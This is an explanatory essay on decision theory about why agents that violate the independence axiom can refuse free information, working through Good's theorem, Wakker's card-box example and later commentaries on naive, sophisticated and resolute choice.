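# Why agents that violate the independence axiom may refuse free information

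## What free information is worth to an expected-utility maximiser

Standard decision theory holds that an agent facing uncertainty should maximise expected utility. An agent that does so never has reason to refuse free information, because it expects to do at least as well by looking before it chooses as by choosing without looking. I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that any agent that violates the independence axiom, one of the rules of the standard theory, will face some choice in which it would rather not have the information.

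### Lotteries, mixtures and the independence axiom

A lottery is a list of possible prizes with the probability of each. Lottery A pays $50 for certain, which counts as a lottery with one prize. Lottery B pays $120 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. B pays $60 on average, but a cautious agent might still take A, because the first $50 matters more to it than the next $70. Utility is a number for how much the agent values a prize. Suppose that for this agent $0 has utility 0, $50 has utility 0.6 and $120 has utility 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. A has an expected utility of 0.6 and B has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent takes A.

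A mixture is a lottery that gives one lottery if a chance event happens and another if it does not. Suppose the mixing event is a draw from an urn with one red ball and three white ones. On red the agent gets lottery A, a sure $50, and on white it gets lottery C, which pays nothing. This mixture amounts to a 1/4 chance of $50. Replacing A with B, a 1/2 chance of $120, gives a 1/8 chance of $120. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker's argument relies on treating a mixture as the single lottery obtained by multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding those that lead to the same prize. Two draws in a row then count as the same lottery as a single draw with the same final odds.

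Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer A mixed with C to B mixed with C in the same proportions. For example, an agent that prefers a sure $50 to a 1/2 chance of $120 must also prefer a 1/4 chance of $50 to a 1/8 chance of $120. To see the reasoning, suppose the agent chooses A or B and then draws a ball. It gets C if the ball is white, whatever it chose, so its choice matters only if the ball is red, and then it faces the original choice between A and B. Someone might still understandably break the rule, because once both prizes are unlikely, A no longer has the certainty that made it attractive, and $120 is much more than $50.

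An expected-utility maximiser cannot violate the independence axiom. A mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has expected utility p × EU(A) + (1 − p) × EU(C). Replacing A with B leaves the C term unchanged, so the two mixtures differ by p × (EU(A) − EU(B)), which has the same sign as EU(A) − EU(B). In the example, the mixtures have expected utilities of 0.15 and 0.125. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the independence condition to characterise expected-utility maximisation, and Wakker notes that critics have objected to the condition ever since.

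### Measuring the value of information

The value of information is what the agent's situation is worth with the information minus what it is worth without it, judged before the information arrives. For an expected-utility maximiser, this is the best expected utility available after each possible signal, averaged over the signals, minus the expected utility of the best choice it could make now.

An agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40%. If it carries the umbrella, its utility is 7 whatever the weather. If it doesn't, its utility is 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Without further information, its expected utility is 7 with the umbrella and 0.6 × 10 = 6 without it, so it carries the umbrella.

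Perfect information removes all uncertainty about which outcome each option would give. An agent that knew the weather in advance would carry the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, for an average of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.8, the increase over the best average the agent can get without it.

An ordinary forecast removes only some of the uncertainty. In this example, 40 of 100 days like this one are wet. The forecaster predicts rain on 40 days, and it rains on 30 of them. She predicts dry weather on the other 60, and it rains on 10 of them. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

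| | Forecast of rain (40 days) | Forecast of dry weather (60 days) | All 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| No umbrella | 2.5 | 8.33 | 6 |
| Best choice | 7 | 8.33 | 7 |

An agent that hears the forecast before choosing gets 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 8.33 = 7.8 on average, compared with 7 without it, so the forecast is worth 0.8.

On 10 of the hundred days, the agent trusts the forecast, leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked. The value of information is an average calculated beforehand, so information that is worth having can still lead to a bad outcome. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example in which a coin toss selects either an urn of black marbles or an urn of white ones. The agent may bet on the colour of a marble drawn from the selected urn, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. Betting without knowing the urn has an expected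 utility of 1. Learning which urn was selected before deciding raises this to 1.5, because the agent then bets only when the urn is black. Half the time, though, the agent learns that the urn is white, and its expected utility drops to 0.

Information can also be worth nothing, if it would not change the agent's choice. The agent leaves its umbrella at home only if the chance of rain, p, is below 30%, where 10 × (1 − p) exceeds 7. A forecast that puts the chance at either 35% or 45% gives the agent some information about the weather, but it will carry the umbrella in both cases.

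One can also express the value of information as a price. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) defines the expected value of perfect information as the price at which a decision maker is indifferent between buying the information and going without it.

The agent subtracts the price from every outcome before calculating its utilities, so the most it would pay for information generally doesn't equal the difference between its expected utilities with and without that information, though the two have the same sign. The same definition can be reversed to give the most an agent would pay to stay ignorant, which is never more than zero for an expected-utility maximiser.

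### Why the value is never negative

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse named Eclipse could work out its chances from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and everything else she knows. Ayer asked why she should prefer the second probability when both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's reply and a similar, earlier argument about repeated bets, which Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931.

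The proof takes three steps. Write V(a | s) for the expected utility of act a once signal s has arrived.

1. The expected utility of an act chosen now equals the average of V(a | s) over the signals, weighted by their probabilities. In the table, going without an umbrella is worth 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 8.33 = 6.
2. Call the best act now a*. It is still available after every signal, so the best act after signal s is worth at least V(a* | s).
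3. Average over the signals. The left side becomes what the agent's situation is worth with the information, and the right side what it is worth without it.

In symbols, Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ V(a | s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · V(a | s). Bradley and Steele summarise this by saying that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to setting taxes. If a government wants the highest total income, choosing the best tax regime for each state separately cannot do worse than imposing a single regime on the whole country. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when the same act is best after every signal, as with the vague forecast.

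Ramsey (1990), in manuscript pages from the 1920s published long after his death, drew the same result as a curve. In the umbrella example, the curve shows the best available utility at each probability of rain. It starts at 10 when rain is impossible, falls in a straight line to 7 at a probability of 30%, and stays flat from there. The curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. The forecast moves the agent's belief from 40% to either 75% or about 17%. At 40%, the line joining those two points on the curve has a height of 7.8, while the curve has a height of 7. Ramsey's own curve bent everywhere because his agent could adjust its act by small degrees, so he found a strictly positive gain from any relevant evidence. With only two acts to choose from, the curve has straight stretches, and a relevant signal can be worth nothing if it moves the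 agent's belief only within one of them.

### What the proof takes for granted

For the proof, free information must be true, cost nothing, and inform the agent about the world without changing the options or how much the agent values the outcomes. This rules out cases where knowing spoils the outcome, such as Bradley and Steele's examples of a friend who reveals the end of a novel or the details of a surprise party. It also rules out tests that remove an option. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and, when asked whether he is sure it is dry, replies that he lit it a little while ago to check.

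The information must also be private to the agent, or at least other people must not react to the agent having it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which lists known ways for Good's theorem to fail, credits Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that others' responses can leave people worse off. Similarly, the agent's act must not change the probabilities of the states the agent is uncertain about. This requirement holds for carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, but it may fail in a game, where an opponent may well respond to a player's habits.

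A further condition is that the agent must be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means replacing its probability for each hypothesis with the probability of that hypothesis given the signal, and that it will then choose the best act by those new probabilities. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the first part with a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a failure of the second with a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an expected-utility maximiser that is merely unsure whether it will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free evidence.

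Finally, the agent must be free to ignore the signal. Suppose it must carry the umbrella if a coin lands heads and leave it at home on tails. It then averages 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, half a point less than if it always carried the umbrella. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) has a similar result for an agent that holds a range of probabilities and judges each policy by its lowest expected value. A signal can have negative value for that agent if it must act on what it sees, but not if it may settle on one action whatever the signal.

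Most everyday reluctance to know arises because one of these conditions fails. A patient may skip a free genetic test because knowing a bad result would itself make the next twenty years less happy. A smoker may avoid reading about his risks because he doubts his own later choices and suspects that a reassuring figure would tempt him to smoke more. Someone else may decline the test because an insurer would see the result and raise the premium. All of these people could satisfy the independence axiom, so their cases are no evidence about agents that violate it.

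### Where other agents part ways with the proof

The third step relies on the independence axiom. Before the signal arrives, the agent faces a mixture of lotteries, and the signal determines which one it gets, such as one lottery if the forecast is rain and another if it is dry. If the agent obeys independence, replacing one part of the mixture with something it prefers improves the whole mixture, so choosing the best option after each signal also gives it a better prospect beforehand. Without independence, an agent may prefer one option after the signal but, beforehand, prefer the mixture that contains the other. The freedom to ignore the signal is then less useful, because the agent decides whether to ignore it after receiving it, using the preferences it has at that point.

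The agent's next choice depends on how it treats its future choices. A naive agent makes a plan without foreseeing that it will abandon it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks its present move accordingly, working backwards from the last decision. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and follows it even when it would later prefer not to.

The second step can also fail, because it assumes that the agent picks the best act after each signal. A threshold satisficer does not always do that. It treats all options whose expected value is at least a threshold t as equally acceptable, and if no option reaches t, it takes the best one. Suppose the umbrella figures are values and t is 5. Without a forecast, carrying the umbrella (7) and going without (6) both pass, so the agent needs a tie-breaking rule, such as tossing a coin or taking whichever option comes first. If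 t is 6.5, only the umbrella passes, and if t is 9, neither option does. In both cases the satisficer carries the umbrella, as a maximiser would.

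## Constructing the choice in which the agent refuses to know

Wakker started from a violation of the independence axiom and constructed a choice around it in which the agent would turn down free information. Anyone who knows where an agent violates the axiom can construct such a choice the same way.

### The procedure

Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. Take a third lottery, C, and an uncertain event. The A-mixture gives A if the event happens and C if it doesn't. The B-mixture is the same, with B in place of A. An agent that satisfies the independence axiom would prefer the A-mixture, but suppose this one prefers the B-mixture. Constructing the choice then takes five steps.

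1. Ask the agent to choose between the A-mixture and the B-mixture.
2. Before it chooses, offer to tell it, free of charge, whether the mixing event has happened. The agent may accept or decline.
3. Work out what it gets by declining. It chooses without the news, so it takes the B-mixture, which it prefers.
4. Work out what it gets by accepting. If the event hasn't happened, it gets C whichever mixture it picks. If the event has happened, picking a mixture amounts to picking A or B, and it picks A. Judged beforehand, accepting gives the agent A if the event happens and C otherwise, which is the A-mixture.
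5. Compare the two. Accepting the news amounts to choosing the A-mixture and declining it amounts to choosing the B-mixture. The agent prefers the B-mixture, so it declines.

The agent refuses the information only if it is sophisticated, meaning it foresees that it will pick A once it knows the event has happened. A naive agent would expect to stick with the B-mixture, so it would see no harm in learning whether the event happened, and it would end up with the A-mixture.

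Step 4 also assumes that, once the event has happened, the agent compares A and B just as it would if C had never been possible. Wakker (1999), in *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles*, calls this forgone-event independence. Some critics of expected utility reject this assumption, and an agent that follows their view might still pick B at that point.

### A worked example

For a similar problem, Wakker used a box of 100 numbered cards, of which cards 1 to 11 are blue and the rest are red. Suppose someone draws a card and lays it face down. If it is red, the agent gets 100 points. If it is blue, the agent gets either a sure 100 points or a gamble that gives 130 points on cards 1 to 10 and nothing on card 11. The mixing event is drawing a blue card, which has probability 0.11.

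The agent chooses between two mixtures. If the card is blue, the safe plan gives it the sure 100 and the gamble plan gives it the gamble.

| | Cards 1–10 (blue) | Card 11 (blue) | Cards 12–100 (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble plan | 130 | 0 | 100 |

This agent values a lottery by starting with the lowest prize and adding each step up to a higher prize, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. For three prizes x₁ < x₂ < x₃, the value is

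V = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × P(at least x₂)² + (x₃ − x₂) × P(at least x₃)².

Squaring lowers every probability between 0 and 1, so the agent is cautious. For example, it values a coin toss for 100 points at only 25.

The squared-chance rule above values a coin toss between 100 and 101 points at 100 + 1 × 0.25 = 100.25. Squaring the chance of each prize separately would value the toss at 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, less than a sure 100, even though the toss never yields less than 100. In *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, Wakker questioned the seemingly natural way of transforming probabilities and recommended anticipated utility, which Quiggin introduced in 1982. The squared-chance rule is a simple case of anticipated utility.

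**If the agent knows the card is blue**, the sure option is worth 100. The gamble pays 130 on ten of the eleven blue cards, so it is worth 0 + 130 × (10/11)² = 107.4. The agent takes the gamble.

**If the agent doesn't know the colour.** The safe plan pays 100 on every card, so it is worth 100. The gamble plan pays nothing on card 11, at least 100 on the other 99 cards, and 130 on ten of them. Its value is

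0 + 100 × 0.99² + 30 × 0.10² = 98.01 + 0.30 = 98.31.

The agent takes the safe plan. In the procedure, A is the gamble, and B and C are each a sure 100. The agent prefers A to B, but it prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C.

Someone offers to tell the agent the card's colour. If the agent declines, it takes the safe plan, worth 100. If it accepts, it gets 100 when the card is red and takes the gamble when it is blue. Overall, accepting gives a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 130, the same as in the gamble plan. Accepting is therefore worth 98.31, and the value of the information is 98.31 − 100 = −1.69.

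The agent would also pay any fee below 1.69 points to stay ignorant. A fee of c points lowers every prize by c. The lowest prize falls by c, while the steps between prizes and their chances stay the same, so the value of any lottery falls by exactly c. If the agent pays c not to know the colour, its safe plan is worth 100 − c, which it prefers to 98.31 as long as c is less than 1.69.

The reversal comes from how the agent weighs the possible gain and loss from taking the gamble instead of the sure 100. Once it knows the card is blue, the risk of getting nothing lowers the gamble's value by 100 × (1 − (10/11)²) = 17.4 points, and the chance of an extra 30 raises it by 30 × (10/11)² = 24.8. Before it knows the colour, the risk of getting nothing is only 1% and subtracts 1.99 points, nearly twice what it would subtract for an agent that averaged the prizes. The chance of an extra 30 is now 10%,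 which adds only 0.30 points, a tenth of the 3 points it would add to the average. Learning that the card is blue makes both outcomes more likely, but it increases the value of the possible gain by more than it increases the loss from the risk of getting nothing.

Once the agent had heard the news, it wouldn't regret hearing it. If the card is red, it has 100 points, and if the card is blue, it has a gamble that it values at 107.4. Either way, it then has something it values at 100 points or more, yet beforehand it would have given up points not to be told.

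### How far the claim goes

Wakker claimed that someone who violates independence will sometimes decline free information, but the same agent has no objection to it in many choices. Suppose the gamble in the example paid a different prize on cards 1 to 10. If the prize is below 121, the agent prefers the sure 100 whether or not it knows the card is blue, and if the prize is above 299, it prefers the gamble either way. The news is worth nothing at these prizes because it wouldn't change the agent's choice. The agent refuses the news only if the prize is between 121 and 299, and the amount it would give up to avoid the news falls from almost 1.78 points to zero as the prize rises within that range.

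The agent's refusal also depends on the prize for a red card. Suppose red cards pay nothing and the gamble again pays 130. The safe plan is then an 11% chance of 100 points, worth 100 × 0.11² = 1.21, and the gamble plan is a 10% chance of 130, worth 130 × 0.10² = 1.30. The agent prefers the gamble both before and after hearing the colour. The same rule still violates independence elsewhere, but this choice doesn't reveal the violation.

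The kind of news matters too. The agent would accept perfect information, such as the number on the card, even in the original example.

An agent can also violate independence in the other direction, preferring the sure prize once it has the news. In Wakker's 1999 example, a blue card offers a choice between a sure $10 million and a 10/11 chance of $50 million, and a red card pays nothing. Most people he asked would take the sure $10 million when choosing between those two lotteries alone, but would rather have a 10% chance of $50 million than an 11% chance of $10 million. Of 26 subjects, mostly econometricians at Tilburg, 18 violated independence. By Wakker's procedure, someone with these preferences should refuse to learn the colour of the card. If they learned it was blue, they would take the sure $10 million, so agreeing to learn the colour means accepting an 11% chance of $10 million,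 which they like less than a 10% chance of $50 million. The subjects chose only between lotteries, so the experiment gives evidence that people violate the axiom but doesn't show that they would refuse the information.

An agent can also violate independence by being indifferent in one comparison and not in the other. If the gamble pays 121, the agent values it at 121 × (10/11)² = 100 and is indifferent between it and the sure 100, though it still prefers the safe plan beforehand. It might then pick either option after a blue card, so we can't say what it will do if it accepts the news. If the prize is 122 instead, the agent takes the gamble after a blue card, and the gamble plan is still worth only 98.23 beforehand. Wakker left out the cases with indifference because they are analogous but more tedious.

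### Objections that Wakker raised himself

One of three objections Wakker considered in the 1988 paper is that receiving the news may change the situation in ways the analysis leaves out. He replied that the argument needs a ceteris paribus condition, which amounts to the requirements for free information given earlier, and he admitted that real cases often fail to meet it. If someone declines news because they fear it or don't want responsibility for acting on it, Wakker would include the fear or responsibility in the description of the outcomes rather than treat the refusal as a reason to give up independence.

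A referee raised another objection, that the argument may assume dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent always agrees in advance with the choices it will make later. If it did, Wakker would have assumed what he set out to defend, because dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence. He replied that the argument only requires the agent to foresee its later choice. In the card example, the agent knows that it will take the gamble if it learns that the card is blue. It would rather bind itself in advance to the sure 100, but it can't. The argument relies on this disagreement between the agent's earlier and later preferences.

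His reply works for the choice he describes, in which the agent cannot commit itself. It also shows that the agent refuses because it both violates independence and lacks a commitment device.

The remaining objection is that an agent may welcome news because it makes a decision easier to analyse, whether or not the agent accepts independence. After a red card, for example, the agent has nothing left to work out. Wakker answered by assuming that the agent neither likes nor dislikes analysing its situation, which he counted as part of the ceteris paribus condition.

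He conceded that these replies can make the argument look circular, because a defender could dismiss every apparent counterexample by claiming that it violates the ceteris paribus condition. He suggested that readers might take the paper as a proposal about what decision theorists should mean by terms such as "outcome" and "information". The possible circularity is a problem for using the result to argue for independence, but it doesn't affect the calculation in the card example, where the agent's rule for valuing lotteries and the content of the news are both explicit.

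### One mixing event or two

The *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* published three comments on the paper in 1989, with a reply by Wakker. Sobel pointed out that Wakker uses a single mixing event for both mixtures. In the example, the same card decides what the agent gets under the safe plan and under the gamble plan. A mixture does not require this, since each plan could have its own box of cards and a separate draw.

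If the agent can learn the colours of both cards before it chooses a plan, the information may be useful in a new way. Suppose that red cards give 108 points, slightly more than the 107.4 at which the agent values the gamble. With a single box, the safe plan is worth 100 + 8 × 0.89² = 106.34 and the gamble plan is worth 108 × 0.99² + 22 × 0.10² = 106.07. The agent, which violates independence, would give up about 0.27 points to avoid learning the colour.

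With two boxes, an informed agent can choose whichever plan has drawn a red card. It has to accept a blue card only if both cards are blue, which has a probability of 0.11² = 0.0121, and in that case it takes the gamble. Before the agent learns the colors, this prospect is worth about 107.77. The agent would now rather know the colors, although its preferences over lotteries haven't changed.

Sobel concluded that separate draws preserve Wakker's result only when the agent ranks the fixed lottery between the other two. The result also survives in the original example, where the fixed lottery and the safe option are both a sure 100 and the gamble is the best option. The agent therefore takes the gamble plan whenever its card is blue and otherwise gets 100. Accepting the news is still worth 98.31.

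Sobel said that one could read Wakker as claiming only that an agent that violates independence can face a choice in which it refuses information. Wakker replied that this was the right reading. Sobel's point does not undermine this claim, because the person constructing the choice can use the same mixing event for both mixtures.

Sobel also proposed the order of events used in the card example, in which the draw comes first and the agent then decides whether to hear the result. He thought this version simpler and perhaps more provocative, because the card already has a colour and the agent is paying not to see it. Wakker liked it but expected some readers to object that a completed draw is no longer really random. He had worded the 1988 paper to allow either order. Fifteen years later, in *On Wakker’s Critique of Allais–Preferences* (2004), Sobel repaired what he saw as a weak point in the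 argument and then argued that an aversion to information can be reasonable for the same reasons as the preferences that violate independence.

### Planning before the news

Irving LaValle, of Tulane University's business school, assured Wakker that the argument was valid and not circular. He thought it also settled a dispute over whether agents that violate independence should make a series of decisions by working backwards from the last choice or by listing every complete plan in advance and picking the best. LaValle and a co-author had recommended complete plans in 1986, and others had replied that such agents should prefer to decide after the uncertainty resolves. LaValle considered that reply untenable after Wakker's paper. This puzzled Wakker, because he had shown that an agent that never prefers to choose before the uncertainty resolves must satisfy independence. As he saw it, LaValle's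 opponents were advising agents that violate independence to satisfy it, and he said he sympathised with that advice.

LaValle also warned that planning in advance takes a lot of computation. An agent that will see one of ten signals and then pick one of two acts already has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans to compare. It cannot simplify the problem by replacing a later decision with a sure prize that it values equally. In the card example, the agent values its position after a blue card at 107.44 points. If it treats a blue card as a sure 107.44, hearing the colour seems to offer an 89% chance of 100 and an 11% chance of 107.44, which is worth 100 + 7.44 × 0.11² = 100.09. The agent would then accept the news and even give up as much as 0.09 points for it, though the news is worth −1.69 in the full calculation.

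The two answers differ because in the shortcut the agent values the gamble on its own and then values the mixture, while in Wakker's argument the agent multiplies out all the chances first. Some theorists who reject independence think an agent should value a lottery in stages, as in the shortcut, and such an agent would have no reason to refuse this news. LaValle didn't accept that approach, and he thought an agent that violates independence would have to plan for every aspect of the future that matters to it.

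He suspected that most violations come from describing outcomes badly. Getting nothing on card 11 after turning down a sure 100 may feel worse than getting nothing when no sure prize was available. If the outcomes include that regret, the preferences may satisfy independence. Wakker was sympathetic, though he mentioned the economist Mark Machina's argument that outcomes described so fully would become too complicated to work with.

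### Must a rational agent welcome information?

David Kelsey, an economist at the Australian National University, accepted the proof but asked whether rational agents must welcome information. His hardest case was a test for a gene that would kill him at around 40. He might decline the test to avoid years of knowing he would die young, even if the result would change none of his options. Kelsey thought Wakker's argument implied that declining would be irrational.

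Wakker replied that someone should be indifferent to the test if the result would affect neither their actions nor their utility, and added that real cases wouldn't meet that condition. He suspected that Kelsey's example involves a change in utility. If so, the person can decline the test and still satisfy independence, like the patient described earlier. This explanation doesn't apply to the agent in the card example, because its prizes are points, and it values each of them the same whether or not it knows the colour of the card.

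Kelsey also observed that the news in Wakker's construction is worthless to an expected-utility maximiser. In the card example, to an agent that averages the points, the gamble is worth 118.2 on a blue card and the gamble plan is worth 102 beforehand. The agent chooses the gamble both times, so it gains nothing by learning the colour. Kelsey wondered whether this meant that no decision rule gives new information a strictly positive value. It doesn't, since the weather forecast in the umbrella example is worth 0.8 to an expected-utility maximiser.

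Kelsey's remaining complaint was that "agents should never mind receiving information" is too specific a principle to start from, and he wanted someone to derive it from more basic assumptions. Wakker's reply didn't offer a derivation but addressed Kelsey's question about what else the principle might imply. Wakker thought that it couldn't imply anything beyond expected-utility maximisation, and that on its own it probably doesn't even require an agent to have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries.

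## When the agent can commit in advance

The agent in the card example turns down the news because it foresees that it will take the gamble after a blue card, and it cannot stop itself. An agent that lacked this foresight, or that could commit to a plan, would respond differently to the same offer.

### Three agents and one box of cards

Under the squared-chance rule, the safe plan is worth 100 points before the draw and the gamble plan is worth 98.31. After a blue card, the gamble is worth 107.4, more than the sure 100. Suppose three agents use this rule, and someone offers to tell each of them the card's colour before they choose.

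The sophisticated agent foresees that it would gamble on a blue card, so it declines the news and takes the safe plan.

The naive agent prefers the safe plan and expects to follow it whether or not it learns the card's colour. It therefore thinks the information is worth nothing, but it has no reason to refuse it, and we can suppose that it accepts. If the card is blue, the agent reconsiders its two options and takes the gamble. It ends up with a plan worth 98.31 by its earlier valuation.

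The resolute agent makes the same plan and also accepts the news, but it takes the sure 100 after a blue card. It does this even though it would prefer the gamble if it considered the two options alone.

| | Hears the colour? | Choice if the card is blue | Worth before the draw | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | No | Sure 100, chosen before the draw | 100 | −1.69 |
| Naive | Yes | Gamble | 98.31 | Expects 0, gets −1.69 |
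| Resolute | Yes | Sure 100 | 100 | 0 |

The naive agent can also lose points for certain. Suppose it starts with the gamble plan, and someone offers to replace it with the safe plan for 1 point. The agent accepts, because 99 is more than 98.31. If the card is blue, the same person offers to replace the sure 100 with the gamble for another 7 points, and the agent accepts again. It now has the gamble it started with and has lost 8 points. If the card is red, it has lost 1 point.

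The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes a trade of this kind and argues that resolute and sophisticated agents both escape it. The resolute agent gives up the first point, refuses the second trade and keeps 99 points. The sophisticated agent refuses the first trade because it foresees the second. This leaves it with the gamble plan at 98.31, while an agent that could trust itself would have had 99. If the sophisticated agent doesn't know that the second offer is coming, it loses the same points as the naive agent.

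A sophisticated agent would therefore give up points for a way to bind itself. Suppose someone will announce the colour whether or not the agent wants to hear it. The agent would give up as much as 1.69 points for a device that locks in the sure 100. It would give up at most the same amount to avoid hearing the announcement, because declining the news and choosing immediately has the same effect as the device. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, summarises the view of the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, who sees such refusals as a trade-off between information and commitment. An agent may turn down information when committing itself is worth more.

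### Choosing a whole policy

A policy specifies what the agent will do after each possible signal. An agent that chooses a policy beforehand and carries it out never gives information a negative value, provided that it can choose a policy that ignores the signal, such as taking the safe plan whatever the colour.

The proof is short. Let V be the agent's rule for valuing lotteries, which need not be expected utility. Without the news, the agent picks the act a with the highest V(a). With the news, it picks the policy δ with the highest V(δ). The policy "do a whatever the signal" leads to the same lottery as doing a without the news, so it has the same value. Every option the agent had without the news is still on its list, and therefore

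max V(δ) over all policies ≥ max V(a) over all acts.

Good's proof needs independence because its agent picks the best act separately after each signal. An agent that can commit in advance makes only one comparison, before any signal arrives, so the argument does not need independence.

The news can also benefit a resolute agent when a sophisticated agent would refuse it. Suppose the announcer says whether the card is red, is numbered 1 or 2, or is numbered 3 to 11. The resolute agent plans to gamble only on cards 1 and 2, where it is certain to win, a policy worth 100 + 30 × 0.02² = 100.012. The sophisticated agent knows that it would also gamble on cards 3 to 11, because winning on eight cards out of nine is worth 130 × (8/9)² = 102.7. It would end up with the gamble plan again, so it prefers not to hear the news.

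### When the agent must act on the signal

The same guarantee holds for an agent that judges each policy by its lowest expected value over a range of probabilities, as long as the agent is allowed to ignore the signal. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Rowan Iskandar gives an example of what such an agent can lose when it isn't allowed to ignore the signal.

His example amounts to a bet on two coins. The agent will see the first coin but not the second. Each lands heads half the time, but the agent doesn't know the probability that they match, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can bet that they match, winning 1 if they do and losing 1 if they don't, or stay out and get 0. The bet's lowest expected value is −1, so the agent stays out.

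Suppose the agent must let its choice depend on the first coin, for instance by betting on heads and staying out on tails. It bets half the time, and if the coins never match, it loses 1 whenever it bets. The policy's lowest expected value is therefore −1/2. The same is true of the opposite policy, so the value of the signal is −1/2. If the agent may stay out whatever the coin shows, the value rises to 0. The agent learns nothing from the first coin about whether the two match, so the loss comes entirely from being forced to respond to it.

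Being allowed to ignore a signal helps an agent only if it will actually do so. Suppose, with the same coins, that a bet wins 3 if the second coin is heads and loses 1 if it is tails. Before seeing anything, the agent values this bet at 1, because the second coin lands heads half the time under every distribution. Then it sees that the first coin is heads. If the coins always match, the second is certainly heads, and if they never match, it is certainly tails. An agent that updates each of its distributions now thinks the second coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest expected value is −1, so the agent declines it. It would also decline if the first coin were tails.

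A sophisticated agent foresees this and would give up as much as 1 to avoid seeing the first coin. The agent is permitted to adopt a policy of betting regardless of what the coin shows, which is worth 1, but it knows it won't follow through. Iskandar's theorem applies to an agent that evaluates policies before the signal arrives and then follows the one it chose.

Iskandar says that analysts in medical research are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence, so the value of information can't be negative. This holds for a health agency that fixes its decision rule before a trial. But if the agency meets again after seeing the results and judges each treatment by its new worst case, it may be in the same position as the agent with the coins.

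### Risks the agent has already borne

The resolute agent takes the sure 100 after a blue card, although it would choose the gamble if it considered only its present options. *On The Independence Axiom* traces this kind of choice to a 1990 book by the philosopher Edward McClennen and argues that it resembles keeping any commitment that one would now prefer to break. The essay connects it to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent that violates independence must give up dynamic consistency, consequentialism, or both. Dynamic consistency means always following earlier plans, and consequentialism means always choosing by looking only at what can still happen.

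In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) gave up consequentialism without asking the agent to act against its preferences. He argued that its preferences after the news should take account of the risks it has already run. In the card example, an agent that has drawn a blue card still counts the 89% chance it had of drawing a red one. It compares a sure 100 on every card with the whole gamble plan and values them at 100 and 98.31, as it did before the draw. It still prefers the sure 100, so it has no wish to depart from its plan. The news neither helps nor harms, so the agent has no reason to refuse it.

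Machina thought of a risk the agent has borne as consumed, like a meal. Someone who has eaten lunch chooses dinner differently because she is still full, but it isn't obvious how a red card that never came up changes the agent's state. If it causes relief or regret, one could include the feeling in the description of the outcome, as LaValle suggested, and the preferences might then satisfy independence. Otherwise, a defender of Machina has to hold that the card matters even though it leaves her in the same state.

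Machina's view has odd consequences. Suppose two agents with the same rule each hold a blue card and may take a sure 100 or the gamble. A red card would have given the first agent 100 points and the second nothing. Neither can get a red card now, and their options are identical. On Machina's view, the first should still take the sure 100 and the second should take the gamble, because before the draw the second agent's plan to gamble was worth 1.30 and its plan to take the sure 100 was worth 1.21.

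The agent's choice also depends on how far back it counts past risks. Suppose it reached the box of cards only after missing a 90% chance of winning 200 points. If it includes that chance, the safe plan is worth 100 + 100 × 0.9² = 181 and the gamble plan is worth 100 × 0.999² + 30 × 0.91² + 70 × 0.9² = 181.34, so it should gamble on a blue card. If it counts only from the box, it should take the sure 100. Machina's agent never has to refuse information, but an observer must know which past risks it counts to predict what it will do.

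### Hill's argument about what the agent expects to learn

Brian Hill, of CNRS and HEC Paris, thinks the usual argument miscalculates the value of information for agents that don't know the odds. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or green in an unknown proportion. The agent can bet that a ball drawn from the urn is red or black, or that it is green or black. Winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and the agent judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red or black and 2/3 for green or black, so the agent bets on green or black.

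Suppose the agent then hears that the ball isn't black. The choice is now between a bet on red and a bet on green. The chance of red is at least 1/3, but there may be no green balls, so the agent switches to red. A sophisticated agent sees that accepting this news amounts to taking the bet on red or black. It would be exchanging a value of 2/3 for 1/3, so it refuses the news. Hill gives a parallel example of an investor waiting for the results of a drug trial.

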